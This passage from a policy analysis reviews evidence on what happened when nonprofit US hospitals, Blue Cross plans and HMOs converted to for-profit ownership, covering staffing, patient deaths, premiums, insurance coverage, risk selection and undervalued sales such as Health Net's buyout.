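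Other evidence suggests that private owners were better at raising revenue, though not always from Medicare. Sloan attributes part of the financial improvement at Wesley Medical Center and HealthOne, the two teaching institutions that kept their missions, to the new owners' skill at increasing payments from public programmes. At privatised public hospitals, revenue per patient rose by about 6%, or $485, and the increase appeared in the first year after privatisation. In the revised abstract of their study, Duggan and colleagues attribute this increase to higher prices and a shift towards more profitable patients and services.

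### Did more patients die?

The most alarming result comes from Picone and colleagues, who linked 73,503 hospital admissions of older people to death records and to survey data on each patient's health, income and education. Among patients admitted one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, the chance of dying within a year was 9 percentage points higher than at the same hospital five or more years before conversion, when the unadjusted death rate was about 25%. The difference had disappeared among patients admitted three or more years after conversion.

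The timing matches the staffing figures, which were also at their worst in the first two years. Picone and colleagues suggest that managers cut too deeply, then eased off when they saw the results. The pattern also fits the theory they set out to test, that a profit-seeking hospital will save on care that patients and their doctors cannot easily judge. A death in the ward is easy to notice, but few people will trace a death eight months later to a missing prescription or a hurried discharge. Consistent with this, the increase in deaths within 30 days was smaller and not statistically significant.

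There was no similar rise in deaths at hospitals that left for-profit ownership, which suggests that the rise was not just the temporary disruption any change of owner might cause. However, only 81 hospitals in the patient data did so. Buyers also do not seem to have picked worse hospitals. In one version of the analysis, hospitals that later converted had lower death rates than others in their area, after adjusting for how sick their patients were.

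The size of the effect is harder to accept. The averages in the paper imply that only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions came one to two years after a conversion to for-profit ownership. A 9-point increase among 200 patients is about 18 extra deaths. Allowing for statistical error, the increase could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 17 points, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. In an alternative analysis that compared hospitals within the same area, the increase was 12 points, and 5 points remained after three years, so even the recovery depends on the method.

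Studies that covered more conversions found less harm to patients. Sloan found no effect on deaths in hospital but more complications from pneumonia. Joynt, Orav and Jha looked at the first two years after the conversion year, when Picone and colleagues saw the mortality jump, and found no increase. HealthDay reports that mortality among Medicare patients rose by 0.1 percentage points at converted hospitals and 0.2 at the others. Scores for following recommended treatment also changed little. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that for improving care, "focusing on things like for-profit or nonprofit status is a distraction" (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

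The Incidental Economist notes that most of the earlier conversions took place before the government began publishing quality scores for individual hospitals, which may explain the difference. If publishing scores prevented a rise in deaths, Jha's conclusion is too strong, because ownership would still matter wherever nobody publishes the results. Alternatively, the earlier jump may have been mostly chance. The evidence so far is not enough to separate these explanations, though the small number of admissions makes chance a serious possibility.

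In the 2023 version of their paper, Herpfer and colleagues reported higher death rates after conversion in areas with a single hospital, using county figures for the whole population. The 2024 version used deaths among Medicare patients in each hospital's service area and found no relationship between conversion and deaths. It did find that patients were less satisfied after conversion and less willing to recommend the hospital. That result comes from a before-and-after comparison without the state-law method, because the survey data only began in 2005.

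The evidence of harm is stronger for public hospitals. Duggan and colleagues report in their revised abstract that deaths rose among patients aged 65 and over after privatisation. Deaths also rose among people aged 55 to 64, particularly in low-income markets. The researchers estimate a total of about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period, and $694 million a year in savings for local governments. This is between three and four additional deaths and $2.7 million in savings per hospital each year.

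Research from other countries gives some support. Goodair and Reeves reviewed studies of privatisation in health care, and none found unequivocally positive effects on health, according to the University of Oxford's *New study links hospital privatisation to worse patient care*. Hospitals that went from public to private ownership tended to make more profit, mainly by reducing staff and treating fewer patients with limited insurance. Privatisation was also associated with fewer cleaners per patient and more infections, so saving on staff could plausibly harm patients.

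### Private-equity purchases

A private-equity purchase differs from a conversion in that the firm invests on behalf of a fund that expects to sell the hospital again, usually within several years. Private equity financed 20% of the conversions in the sample of Herpfer and colleagues, but these firms also buy hospitals that are already for-profit.

The best recent evidence covers emergency and intensive care. In 2025 Harvard Medical School described research on all traditional Medicare claims from 2009 to 2019. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* gives the sample as 49 hospitals acquired by private equity and 293 matched hospitals. After acquisition, the acquired hospitals had seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits relative to the matched hospitals, a 13% increase from a starting rate of 52. They also cut salary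 spending by 18% in the emergency department and 16% in intensive care, and full-time staff by 11.6%.

This supports the link between staffing and deaths that Picone and colleagues suspected, and it draws on more than a million emergency visits at the acquired hospitals instead of a few hundred admissions. It does not prove that the staff cuts caused the deaths, because the buyers changed other things at the same time. Results for particular illnesses are less consistent. EMJ's *Private Equity Hospitals and Pulmonary Outcomes* reports that deaths in hospital among pneumonia patients rose by 0.7 points after private-equity purchases, but deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. Some patients who died in these hospitals might otherwise have died shortly after leaving, so the rise may not reflect worse treatment.

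### What moved first

The table lists outcomes in the order they changed after conversion. The outcomes from Duggan and colleagues are for privatised public hospitals, most of which went to nonprofit operators. The table omits many of Herpfer and colleagues' results because their method estimates an average effect, which doesn't show the order of changes.

| Outcome | When it changed | Size of change | Study |
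|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | Conversion year | Sharp fall, partly reversed later | Picone and colleagues |
| Operating margin | Conversion year, then further gains | 6 points higher after three or more years | Picone and colleagues |
| Revenue per patient | First year after | About 6% higher, lasting at least five years | Duggan and colleagues |
| Staff per patient | First year after | 8% lower, lasting at least five years | Duggan and colleagues |
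| Medicaid admissions | First year after | Nearly 15% lower, lasting at least five years | Duggan and colleagues |
| Total margin | Within two years | Up 2.2 points, against 0.4 at other hospitals | Joynt, Orav and Jha |
| Deaths within a year of admission | One to two years after | 9 points higher, then back to the earlier level | Picone and colleagues |
| Number of beds | Three or more years after | About 4% lower | Picone and colleagues |
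| Medicare payment per stay | No change | None | Picone and colleagues |

None of these teams measured charity care, so the table can't show what changed while charity care stayed the same. Sloan came closest to testing this directly. In his hospital records, the proportion of patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid did not change after conversion, but pneumonia complications increased. At the hospitals that Joynt, Orav and Jha studied, margins rose while the proportion of Medicaid patients stayed the same. Across studies, margins and the wage bill changed at once in the 1980s and 1990s, when most researchers found little or no change in the uncompensated care that nonprofits gave after converting.

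The wage bill is therefore a faster indicator than charity care, because a hospital knows its payroll every month and a regulator could ask for it quarterly. But it is much less specific to mission drift. A hospital that stops treating the poor has plainly moved away from its mission, while cutting the accounts department may leave more money for free care. The split between types of staff is therefore more informative than the total, and a fall in wages much larger than the fall in headcount, as in the year of conversion, deserves the closest look.

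### Would these hospitals have closed?

Defenders of conversion reply that many of these hospitals would otherwise have shut. Sloan argues that closure would have left everyone nearby with less care and eliminated more jobs than the new owner cut. The number of general hospitals open to the public fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999, and a hospital in trouble seldom has attractive choices in a shrinking industry. Research he reviews found that without a change of owner, some other outcome, including closure, was often inevitable. Herpfer and colleagues also describe conversion as usually a last resort. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, makes a similar point about public hospitals, many of which were losing money but stayed open because another health system bought them.

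If this is right, most of the studies overstate the harm, because they compare converted hospitals with hospitals that stayed open. A closed hospital has no staff or patients to track, so it drops out of the comparison. The state-law method may have the same problem. If a strict law blocked a sale and the hospital then closed, the nonprofit group would include only the blocked hospitals that survived.

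Some of the privatised hospitals might otherwise have closed, but closure was uncommon among public hospitals. Duggan and colleagues counted 41 that closed or stopped taking inpatients between 2000 and 2018, against about 800 that stayed public, or roughly one in twenty. The privatised hospitals were presumably at greater risk, since they were losing about 4% of revenue on average before privatisation, but a county can subsidise a loss of that size for years if it wants to.

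As a rough calculation, suppose that privatisation is certain to cut a hospital's Medicaid admissions by 15%, and that closure would end all of them. Ignoring what neighbouring hospitals do, privatisation is better for Medicaid patients only if the hospital would otherwise have more than a 15% chance of closing, about three times the closure rate among hospitals that stayed public. Some hospitals surely faced a risk that high, but it is hard to believe that all 258 did.

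Hospitals could also sometimes join a nonprofit operator instead of closing or selling to a for-profit buyer. Nonprofit operators took on 72% of the privatised public hospitals. Herpfer and colleagues examined 1,137 hospital mergers between 2000 and 2014, and only 78 turned a nonprofit into a for-profit. Not every failing hospital could have found a nonprofit partner, and some of those that converted had probably tried. But when a board says that selling to investors is the only way to keep a hospital open, a regulator can check that claim by asking who else was invited to bid.

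## What happened when Blue Cross plans and HMOs converted?

The threat of closure was a weaker argument for converting insurers than for converting hospitals, since some of the large Blue Cross plans wanted capital mainly to grow. The effect of a conversion on customers seems to have depended on the plan's share of the local market. Employers' premiums did not rise afterwards where that share was small, but where it was large they rose by about a tenth, both at the plan and at its competitors. Slightly more people had insurance a few years later, but the gains went mostly to people in good health.

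### What the Blues promised, and how to check it

The first Blue Cross plan grew out of a sick-pay scheme for schoolteachers in Dallas. Its organiser proposed selling them prepaid hospital care just as the stock market crashed in October 1929, and according to Consumer Reports the crash made the teachers keener to buy it. A typical early plan offered 21 days of hospital care for a premium of between 50 cents and $2 a month (Lieber 2017, *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits*). At least 28 state insurance departments regarded these plans as insurance, which only companies with set amounts of capital and reserves could sell. State legislatures, starting with New York's, then passed "enabling acts" that let the plans operate as nonprofits without meeting those rules.

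In exchange for this and their tax exemptions, the plans were supposed to cover the "bad risks", people whom other insurers refused or would cover only at an unreasonable price. By the early 1960s some Blues executives said they would rather be regulated like ordinary insurers, because the public expected the impossible of them. The bargain still had some force in 2014, when California's tax board revoked Blue Shield of California's state tax exemption for failing to offer affordable coverage or other public benefits.

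Economists have used four measures to see whether insurers kept the original bargain after converting. The most familiar are premiums and the uninsured rate. The third is the medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' care. The fourth is risk selection, an insurer's efforts to attract healthy customers and avoid sick ones. Risk selection is the most closely tied to the original promise but the hardest to observe, because an insurer can do it through its prices, the design of its policies or refusals to cover people.

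The medical loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on care, is convenient to track because insurers report it to regulators as a single number, but very different changes can move it by the same amount. If a plan collects $100 million in premiums and spends $85 million on care, its ratio is 85%. Cutting care spending by $5 million would lower the ratio to 80%, and so would raising premium revenue by $6.25 million while spending the same amount on care.

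| What the plan does | Premiums | Spending on care | Medical loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $85 million | 85% |
| Raises prices by 10% and keeps every customer | $110 million | $85 million | 77% |
| Gets hospitals and doctors to accept 10% less | $100 million | $76.5 million | 77% |
| Sheds its sickest customers, who pay $5 million and cost $12 million | $95 million | $73 million | 77% |

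The price rise hurts customers as a whole, the discount hurts hospitals and doctors, and the last change hurts the sickest customers. A regulator who saw only the ratio could not tell which of the three had happened.

Comparing two insurers' ratios is even riskier. The American Prospect reported that in 1995 Kaiser spent 96.8% of its revenue on care, while the newly converted Blue Cross of California spent 73.03%. The comparison has no figure for Blue Cross before it converted. Kaiser also runs its own hospitals and medical groups, so its spending on care may include some administrative costs that another insurer would list separately.

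### Premiums rose where the plan was large

The most careful study of premiums is Leemore Dafny's *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit* (2019), which examines Blues conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. Dafny, an economist at Harvard Business School, used records of insurance that employers bought between 1997 and 2009.

For-profit insurers may choose to enter markets where prices are already rising, so comparing places with many for-profit insurers to places with few would be misleading. A conversion avoids much of this problem because all the plan's customers become customers of a for-profit company at once, whatever local prices are doing. The size of the change in each market depends on how many customers the plan already had there. If a plan insures 10% of workers in one city and 40% in another, conversion can add at most 10 points to the for-profit share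 in the first city and 40 points in the second. If for-profit ownership raises prices, premiums should rise more in the second city, even though the company and the year are the same. Dafny therefore used each plan's market share before conversion to predict how far the for-profit share would rise, then compared premiums in markets with larger and smaller predicted rises.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dafny and Ramanarayanan (2012) checked whether premiums had already been moving differently in markets where a Blues plan later converted. According to the passages that The Incidental Economist quotes, premiums had not been, at least compared with markets where a Blues plan had tried to convert and failed.

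On average, premiums changed little after a conversion. In the version of the analysis that covers 47 states, Dafny found that the premium index for fully insured plans, which averaged about 190, rose by 1.6. That is less than 1% and well within statistical error. But the index rose by 18, or almost 10%, in markets where the plan's share before conversion had been high, while it fell by about 4, which is indistinguishable from no change, where the share had been low. Together, these results would give roughly the overall average if a quarter of the customers lived in the high-share markets. In the 2012 version, the rise was about 13% where the plan had held more than the average market share of 20%, and about zero elsewhere.

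In high-share markets, the converted plan's premiums rose by about 15% and its rivals' premiums by about 10%. The result does not depend on any one state, since leaving out each of the 11 in turn gives an estimate of between 16 and 20 index points.

These figures are for fully insured plans, where the insurer bears the cost of claims. Many large employers instead pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Premiums for these self-insured plans rose only about 2% in high-share markets, which could be due to chance.

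The rise took years to build up. The table shows Dafny's year-by-year estimates for fully insured plans as percentages of the average premium index, relative to the period more than three years before conversion.

| Time | Plan had a high share | Plan had a low share |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conversion | 0% | −2% |
| One year before | +2% | −4% |
| Year of conversion | +2% | −4% |
| One year after | +6% | −5% |
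| Two years after | +8% | −6% |
| Three or more years after | +13% | −3% |

None of the figures for low-share markets is statistically distinguishable from zero. In high-share markets, the rise becomes distinguishable from zero one year after conversion. For-profit hospitals, by contrast, cut their wage bills in the year they converted.

The 28 markets are weaker evidence than they appear, because the plans in eight of the 11 states belonged to one company, Anthem, and Lieber dates all eight conversions to 2002. A new pricing strategy at Anthem could therefore account for much of what Dafny attributes to ownership. Anthem would have to have raised prices only where it was strong, which is close to what Dafny thinks for-profit ownership leads to, but the evidence still comes largely from one firm.

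Anthem had also already become a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, before it converted. Dafny separated the types of conversion and found that premiums rose when a mutual became for-profit. They fell by about 8% when a nonprofit converted directly, though under her stricter statistical test the fall could be chance. So the clearest evidence that investor ownership raises premiums comes from companies that had already left the nonprofit form. A mutual has no outside shareholders, so the comparison still bears on what happens when they arrive, but it is less direct evidence about charities than the paper's title suggests.

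### Unused market power

Dafny's explanation is that large nonprofit insurers had market power, meaning they could raise prices without losing many customers, but did not fully use it, whereas for-profit owners did.

In an invented example, a plan has 200,000 customers who each pay $4,000 a year and cost $3,700 to insure and serve, so it makes $60 million. If it is the insurer that every local employer knows, a 10% price rise might drive away only a tenth of its customers. It would then make $700 on each of the remaining 180,000, or $126 million. A small plan with 20,000 customers and plenty of competitors might lose 60% of them after the same increase, and its profit would fall from $6 million to $5.6 million. An owner who cared most about profit would therefore raise prices only at the large plan, while one who cared more about the number of people covered would raise them at neither.

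This fits the rest of the evidence on prices. For-profit and nonprofit insurers charged large employers about the same when both were small. Rivals raised their prices where the Blues plan was large, as companies often do in markets with few sellers, because customers who leave the dominant insurer need another one.

Dafny tested whether better quality could explain the converted plans' higher prices, and found no improvement after conversion. She modelled how employees choose between the plans their employers offer. If a plan attracts more people than its price and features would predict, it presumably has some quality that the data miss. Her estimates were imprecise but pointed towards a decline in quality. For quality to explain the higher prices, rivals in the same markets would also have had to improve by about the same amount, and most of them were national firms that had not been through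 any overhaul.

Prices did not rise where the converting plan was small, as they should have if conversion "creates a culture of greed in the community". PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit*, published by a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, draws that broader conclusion. The American Hospital Association (2019), whose members bargain with these insurers, reported Dafny's result more narrowly and quoted the call for research on quality, innovation and risk selection.

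The uninsured rate did not move much, but enrolment in Medicaid rose by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 13% of people under 65. Dafny says this is consistent with "crowd in", meaning that families who could no longer get or afford private insurance moved to the public programme. If so, part of the cost of conversion fell on taxpayers, and a count of the uninsured would miss it. The estimate is larger in states where the plan had a high share, at 1.7 points, but it does not pass her stricter test there.

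### Coverage rose, mostly among the healthy

Consumer advocates had expected conversion to leave more people without insurance. Lieber tested this with the Census Bureau's annual survey of households, using about two million responses from adults aged 22 to 64 between 1987 and 2008. He compared the rest of the country with 16 states where a Blues plan converted.

Before their plans converted, these states had been losing private coverage relative to the others, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points over a decade and a half. Within a few years of conversion the decline stopped and then reversed. Lieber estimated both a jump at conversion and a change in the yearly trend, because an ordinary before-and-after comparison looks for a single jump and would miss this reversal. Private coverage jumped by 0.9 points and its trend rose by 0.3 points a year, so the effect after five years was 0.9 + 5 × 0.3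 = 2.4 points, or 2.0 points with further controls for state insurance laws. Some people who gained private insurance may have switched from other kinds of cover. The gain in insurance of any kind was 1.4 points, which is 9% fewer uninsured people, or about a million across the 16 states.

The method assumes that the earlier decline would have continued without conversion. If the decline would have levelled off anyway, the gain in private coverage falls from 2.4 points to about 1.9, so the assumption accounts for only part of the gain. A rebound that was coming anyway would be a bigger problem. Lieber's best evidence against this is that private coverage did not rise in places where plans applied to convert and failed, usually because of disputes over what the charity was owed or how much executives would receive.

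Coverage rose most among people on low incomes and people who were not white, the opposite of what the advocates had feared. However, it rose by 2 points among people without a disability, by 0.7 among people with one, and hardly at all among people in fair or poor health. Coverage did not rise after conversion in states that required community rating in the small-employer market, a rule that makes it harder for insurers to pick out healthy groups. It rose by 3.1 points in the other states. Lieber concludes that the converted plans had become more selective, and that the nonprofit Blues had probably been insuring sicker people until then.

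This counts against the argument CareFirst's chief executive made to Maryland's regulators that the Blues had already given up their old role before they converted. But it is weak evidence on its own. The gap between disabled and non-disabled people and the gap between states with and without community rating are both about as large as their margins of error, so either could be due to chance. Lieber can rule out only large losses among the sick. In community-rated states, small-employer coverage could have fallen by up to 5 points.

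### Can both findings be right?

Dafny found higher premiums and Lieber found more people insured. These findings are compatible because they mostly describe different markets. Dafny studied premiums for large employers, whose workers tend to stay insured when prices go up. Lieber's gains came partly from the small-employer market, where a plan that avoided sick groups could offer healthy ones a better price. A converted insurer could charge more to large employers that had few alternatives and less to healthy small groups it wanted to win.

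Lieber also covers more states than Dafny. His 16 are Dafny's 11 plus California, Georgia, Iowa, South Dakota and Virginia, and his estimate falls slightly without California.

Dafny's and Lieber's estimates of coverage are closer than their conclusions suggest. Dafny reports no significant change in the share of people insured, but her estimate was a rise of 0.8 points, with a margin of error from roughly −0.5 to +2.1. Lieber's estimate of 1.4 points is within that range. He argues that earlier studies found no strong evidence that Blues conversions changed coverage because they measured the immediate change, while insurers and their customers take several years to adjust. The studies he names are the 2012 version of Dafny's paper and Conover, Hall and Ostermann (2005).

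Lieber found that Medicaid coverage rose by only 0.1 points, which doesn't necessarily contradict Dafny's larger figure. He counted only working-age adults, about 6% of whom were on Medicaid, while her figures include children, who are much more likely to be enrolled. Families could have moved their children to Medicaid while the parents kept private insurance or went without. Lieber's margin of error is also wide enough to include Dafny's figure.

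The two sets of evidence support each other most on risk selection. Dafny had no information on anyone's health, but she had the medical loss ratios of insurers in each state. The converted plans' ratios hardly changed, while their rivals' rose by 3.4 points from an average of about 85%, even though some rivals were charging higher premiums. Sick customers leaving the converted plan for its competitors would produce this pattern. Lieber's survey, which records people's health but not their insurer, also supports this explanation.

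The two could still conflict on one question. If prices rose in markets that a Blues plan dominated, coverage should have grown least there. Lieber did not split his results by the plan's market share, and Dafny, who did, got estimates too imprecise to settle the question. In one version of her estimates, the gain in coverage shrinks as the plan's share grows, and in another it is slightly smaller in high-share states, but neither difference is statistically clear. Running Lieber's analysis separately for states with strong and weak Blues plans would be a simple test.

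The size of the welfare effect is therefore uncertain, as Lieber acknowledges. A million people gained insurance, and some large employers paid a tenth more. The Blues were set up to serve sick people, some of whom may have lost cover or paid more for it, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### What doctors and hospitals noticed

State officials had to decide on conversions before any of these estimates existed. Hall and Conover (2003) tried to tell them what to expect in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions*, using interviews with people involved, original data analysis, and evidence from regulators' hearings and court cases. They studied California, Georgia, Missouri and Virginia, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*.

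The most visible change was that converted plans pressed doctors and hospitals for deeper discounts. Gray (2003), the journal editor who introduced Hall and Conover's article, names these providers as the group that conversion hurt most. Hall and Conover found little evidence that the plans raised premiums faster than medical costs grew or sharply changed their medical underwriting, the practice of setting terms according to an applicant's health. Overall, they saw no serious statewide harm to affordability or access.

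This seems to conflict with Dafny's results, but differences in timing and in the areas studied explain much of the gap. Most of the conversions she studied took effect in 2002, and premiums in high-share markets took a year to rise noticeably and three or more to rise by 13%. Hall and Conover published in 2003, before most of that rise could have appeared. They also assessed whole states, which can include both cities where the plan is dominant and cities where it is not. They warned that each state and each conversion was different, and that a lack of harm elsewhere was a poor guide to the next case.

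Harder bargaining is an ambiguous sign of mission drift, because an insurer may use the discounts to make insurance cheaper or may keep the money. A nonprofit that never pressed hospitals on price was arguably failing its customers. Doctors and hospitals have an interest in complaining either way, so their complaints are good evidence that the plan's conduct has changed, but not that its customers are worse off.

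Harder bargaining also complicates Dafny's account. A hospital that loses income from the largest insurer in town may try to charge other insurers more. That would raise those insurers' spending on care, and perhaps their premiums, even if no sick customers switched insurers and no rival took advantage of the dominant plan's price rise. Economists disagree about how often hospitals can do this. Higher hospital charges may explain part of what happened at the converted plan's competitors, but they cannot explain why the converted plan's own premiums rose the most.

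Hall and Conover regard conversion as more a process than an event. Industry experts told them that plans had changed their business practices before their conversions were final, and some conversions took more than three years. If plans began to behave differently during that time, a comparison that starts on the legal date would count some of the change in the "before" period and understate the effect. Lieber checked whether coverage rose more where the wait had been longer and found a small difference in that direction, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

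### HMOs

Many more HMOs than Blues plans converted, but there is far less research on the HMOs. In *The Impact of Ownership Conversions on HMO Performance*, Town, Feldman and Wholey (2004) used an industry database to compare each converting HMO with its own record before conversion. They found that conversion had no significant effect on prices, profit margins, days in hospital, doctor visits, or whether the HMO offered Medicare and Medicaid plans.

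The result on margins is the most surprising, since converted hospitals usually became more profitable. One explanation is competition. Most HMOs were for-profit by the late 1990s, so nonprofit HMOs often faced mostly for-profit rivals and may already have had to price as they did. A new owner would then have had little unused market power to draw on. Based on Dafny's findings, conversion should make little difference to prices in that situation.

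That is only a guess, because Town and colleagues, like the early studies of Blues conversions, reported average effects. If a few converting HMOs had dominated their markets and raised prices, an average over all converting HMOs could easily have hidden the increase. Their study seems to be the only direct test of how HMOs performed after conversion.

Beaulieu found that quality scores appeared somewhat lower at the national for-profit companies that typically bought converting plans. This compares different companies at one time, so it is better evidence about the buyers than about how conversion affected the plans they bought.

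### Averages and dominant plans

Average premiums showed no sign of harm after the Blues conversions, because the harm was in the minority of markets where the plan was large. An insurer can raise prices profitably only where it had market power that it was not using, just as a hospital can cut only the charity care it already gives. In both cases the size of the risk depends on how much the nonprofit was giving up for the public's benefit, and regulators can estimate that before they approve a deal.

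For an insurer, market share is the obvious measure to start with, because it is available years before any premium goes up. The threshold need not be very high, since Dafny's "large" plans were those above the average share of 20%, well short of a monopoly. A large share does not prove that a plan has been holding its prices down, because a nonprofit that already charged all it could could have the same share and little room to raise premiums. Comparing the plan's prices and margins with those of for-profit insurers of a similar size elsewhere would help to distinguish the two cases.

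After the deal, the useful comparison is between the insurer's premiums in its strong and weak markets. If premiums rise in both, the cause may be medical costs or a new company-wide policy. A rise only in the strong markets is much harder to explain innocently, but a regulator would have needed at least a year of data to see it and perhaps three to be confident.

The clearest sign of risk selection was a change in competitors' medical loss ratios, while the converted plans' own ratios barely moved. A regulator therefore needs figures from competitors as well as from the company that converted. Records of the applications a plan refuses would be more direct evidence, but neither Dafny nor Lieber had them. Since 2014, federal law has largely stopped insurers from refusing individual customers or charging them more because of their health. A Blues plan that converted today would have to select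 customers in less obvious ways, such as leaving certain specialists or drugs out of its policies, and a regulator would have to look for those instead.

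## What could be seen before a deal closed?

A plan's market share indicates how much harm a conversion could do. Regulators' clearest evidence of whether a particular deal was likely to go wrong was in its terms: who was buying, how they had set the price and how much of the business was moving. Weak finances were the most common sign that a hospital might convert, but they did not reliably predict what would happen afterwards.

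### Weak finances

Mark (1999), whose study Hadley and colleagues summarise, used data on almost every American hospital from 1989 to 1992 and found that poor finances, low local incomes and strong competition from other hospitals all made a change of ownership more likely. Weak finances also preceded later conversions. The 237 hospitals that Joynt, Orav and Jha studied had negative total margins before they converted, according to AJMC's *Financial Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For Profit Status*. In Tennessee, nonprofits that became for-profit had margins roughly 8 percentage points below those of other nonprofits, according to Sloan, Taylor and Conover (2000) in *Hospital Conversions*.

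Few nonprofit hospitals convert, so it is hard to predict which ones will. In the 14 states that Hadley and colleagues studied, 105 nonprofits converted over about 15,000 hospital-years, a rate of 0.7% a year. Their model, which used local conditions, size and services but not profits, gave the hospitals that converted an average predicted chance of 3.3%. That is nearly five times the base rate, but a regulator would still have to watch about 30 hospitals with that score to see one conversion a year on average.

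Financial distress predicts a sale better than it predicts drift because it mainly affects the seller. A board that cannot afford repairs has a reason to look for a buyer, whatever the buyer intends. The buyer can cut only what the hospital still gives, and a hospital short of money may have cut already. The Tennessee figures fit this explanation. Before converting, these nonprofits gave about 2 percentage points less uncompensated care, as a share of patient revenue, than other nonprofits. Afterwards, their margins rose by more than 5 points, while their uncompensated care rose by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

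A sale did not always end the distress. Mark found that 11% of the nonprofits that converted had closed by 1995. Hadley and colleagues found that 16.2% of the converted hospitals they studied had closed by 1996, against 13.2% of the comparison hospitals.

Some of the large insurers were doing well when they sought investors. Blue Cross of California lost $155 million in 1987 but made $201 million in the first nine months of 1992, shortly before it sold shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992). Strong finances are arguably a better reason to question an insurer's deal than weak ones, since a board with ample reserves has to explain why it needs outside capital.

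### A low price and an inside buyer

The best-documented case of undervaluation is Health Net, which had about 840,000 members and was California's second-largest HMO. In March 1991 its managers filed a plan with the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, to convert the organisation and buy it themselves. They did not announce the plan, and its details became public only in late May.

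The plan put Health Net's fair market value, the sum owed to charity, at $108 million. Health Net would pay $15 million in cash and the rest over 15 years out of its own income, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. The 32 managers would put in a total of $1.5 million and take control, in effect buying the company mostly with its own future earnings.

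Anyone with the filing and the latest accounts could have roughly checked the price. The $108 million price was about two and a half times Health Net's 1990 earnings of $42.6 million, whereas hospital chains were paying about eight times earnings, according to Needleman. The two industries differ, and Health Net had lost $60 million over 1987 and 1988, so a cautious valuer might have marked it down, but the gap was wide enough to justify a second opinion.

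The chairman, Roger Greaves, replied that Ernst & Young had reached the figure independently, under the department's guidelines. He also said that the losses had used up two-thirds of Health Net's reserves, and that a nonprofit could not turn to investors to replace them. He later regretted not announcing the plan. Even if Ernst & Young did work independently and follow the guidelines, the price could still have been too low. The American Prospect reports that regulators sometimes counted only an HMO's physical property, leaving out its name, its contracts with doctors and its list of members. A careful, honest accountant who followed such rules would arrive at a figure that was far too low.

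The outside bids were stronger evidence. Pacific Mutual, an insurer, offered $135 million, Shamrock, an investor group, $200 million, and Humana, a hospital company, $225 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer* reported that Qual-Med, an HMO company a fraction of Health Net's size, then offered $300 million. A rival may pay more than a business is worth on its own because it expects to cut costs or remove a competitor. That does not justify the lower price, since the charity was entitled to whatever a willing buyer would pay.

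Health Net's board rejected the early offers and favoured the managers' bid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Directors of Health Net Shun 2 Offers* (1991). Members of the buyout group dominated the board. The department said it could not force the directors to consider any bid more closely, and the bidders had nobody else to approach because a nonprofit has no shareholders. In an ordinary company, a board that turned down nearly three times the price of the bid it favoured would risk a shareholder revolt.

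By November the company had raised its valuation to $127 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan* (1991). The department had cleared 28 earlier HMO conversions, but its new commissioner, Thomas Sayles, held this one back. Under the final 1992 terms, a new foundation received $300 million in cash and 80% of the shares. By 1996 those assets were worth between $800 million and $900 million, roughly eight times the first offer.

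Even this settlement left the managers with a bargain. They paid $1.5 million for the remaining 20% of the shares, which priced all of the equity at $7.5 million. That price made sense only if Health Net was worth barely more than the $300 million in cash it had agreed to hand over. The value of the managers' shares four years later showed that it was worth far more.

Earlier conversions had shown the same gap between the price and later value. The American Prospect lists four.

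| HMO | Value at conversion | Later value | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family Health Plan (FHP), California | $38 million | $135 million, two years later | 3.6 |
| PacifiCare, California | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million, less than a year later | 125 |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | 200 |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | 10 |

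The largest loss in dollars was probably at FHP, where the gap was $97 million, although the smallest valuations stand out more when the gaps are expressed as multiples. FHP's managers bought it. Consumers Union objected that the price was too low, and the state attorney general made the same objection in court, but the conversion went through.

The American Prospect article is by a campaigner who co-directed the Consumers Union office that had fought several of these deals. The campaigner presumably chose the worst examples, so they show how badly regulators could get a price wrong but can't tell us how often that happened.

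### Did hospital buyers underpay too?

Sloan, Taylor and Conover examined ten changes of hospital ownership in North and South Carolina and estimated the annual return each buyer could expect on its outlay. They compared this with the buyer's cost of capital, the return its lenders and investors required. If the expected return is higher, the seller probably charged too little.

In five of the seven sales to for-profit companies, the estimated return was below the cost of capital, so the buyer had, if anything, overpaid. At Hilton Head Hospital the return was −1.8% a year against a cost of capital of 6.8%. One of the two exceptions was Providence Hospital, a joint venture between an order of nuns and the chain Columbia/HCA, where the return was 9.4% and the cost of capital was 7.7%. Sloan and colleagues also cite a GAO analysis of 14 conversions, which found that most buyers had paid too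 much.

The best bargains went to nonprofit and public buyers. Wake County in North Carolina transferred hospital assets of about $400 million to a new nonprofit, which took on $159 million of the county's debt and promised to treat poor patients without the usual subsidy. This was the cheapest sale in the sample, with an estimated return of 253% a year. A regulator who checked for low prices only in sales to for-profit companies would have missed it.

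These returns are partly guesswork, because the researchers had no figures from after the change for eight of the ten hospitals and projected their earnings from what had happened in Tennessee. They also calculated returns assuming the new owners cut costs by a further 20%. Returns rose, roughly matching the cost of capital at Mary Black Hospital but still falling short of it at Byerly, Cape Fear and Hilton Head.

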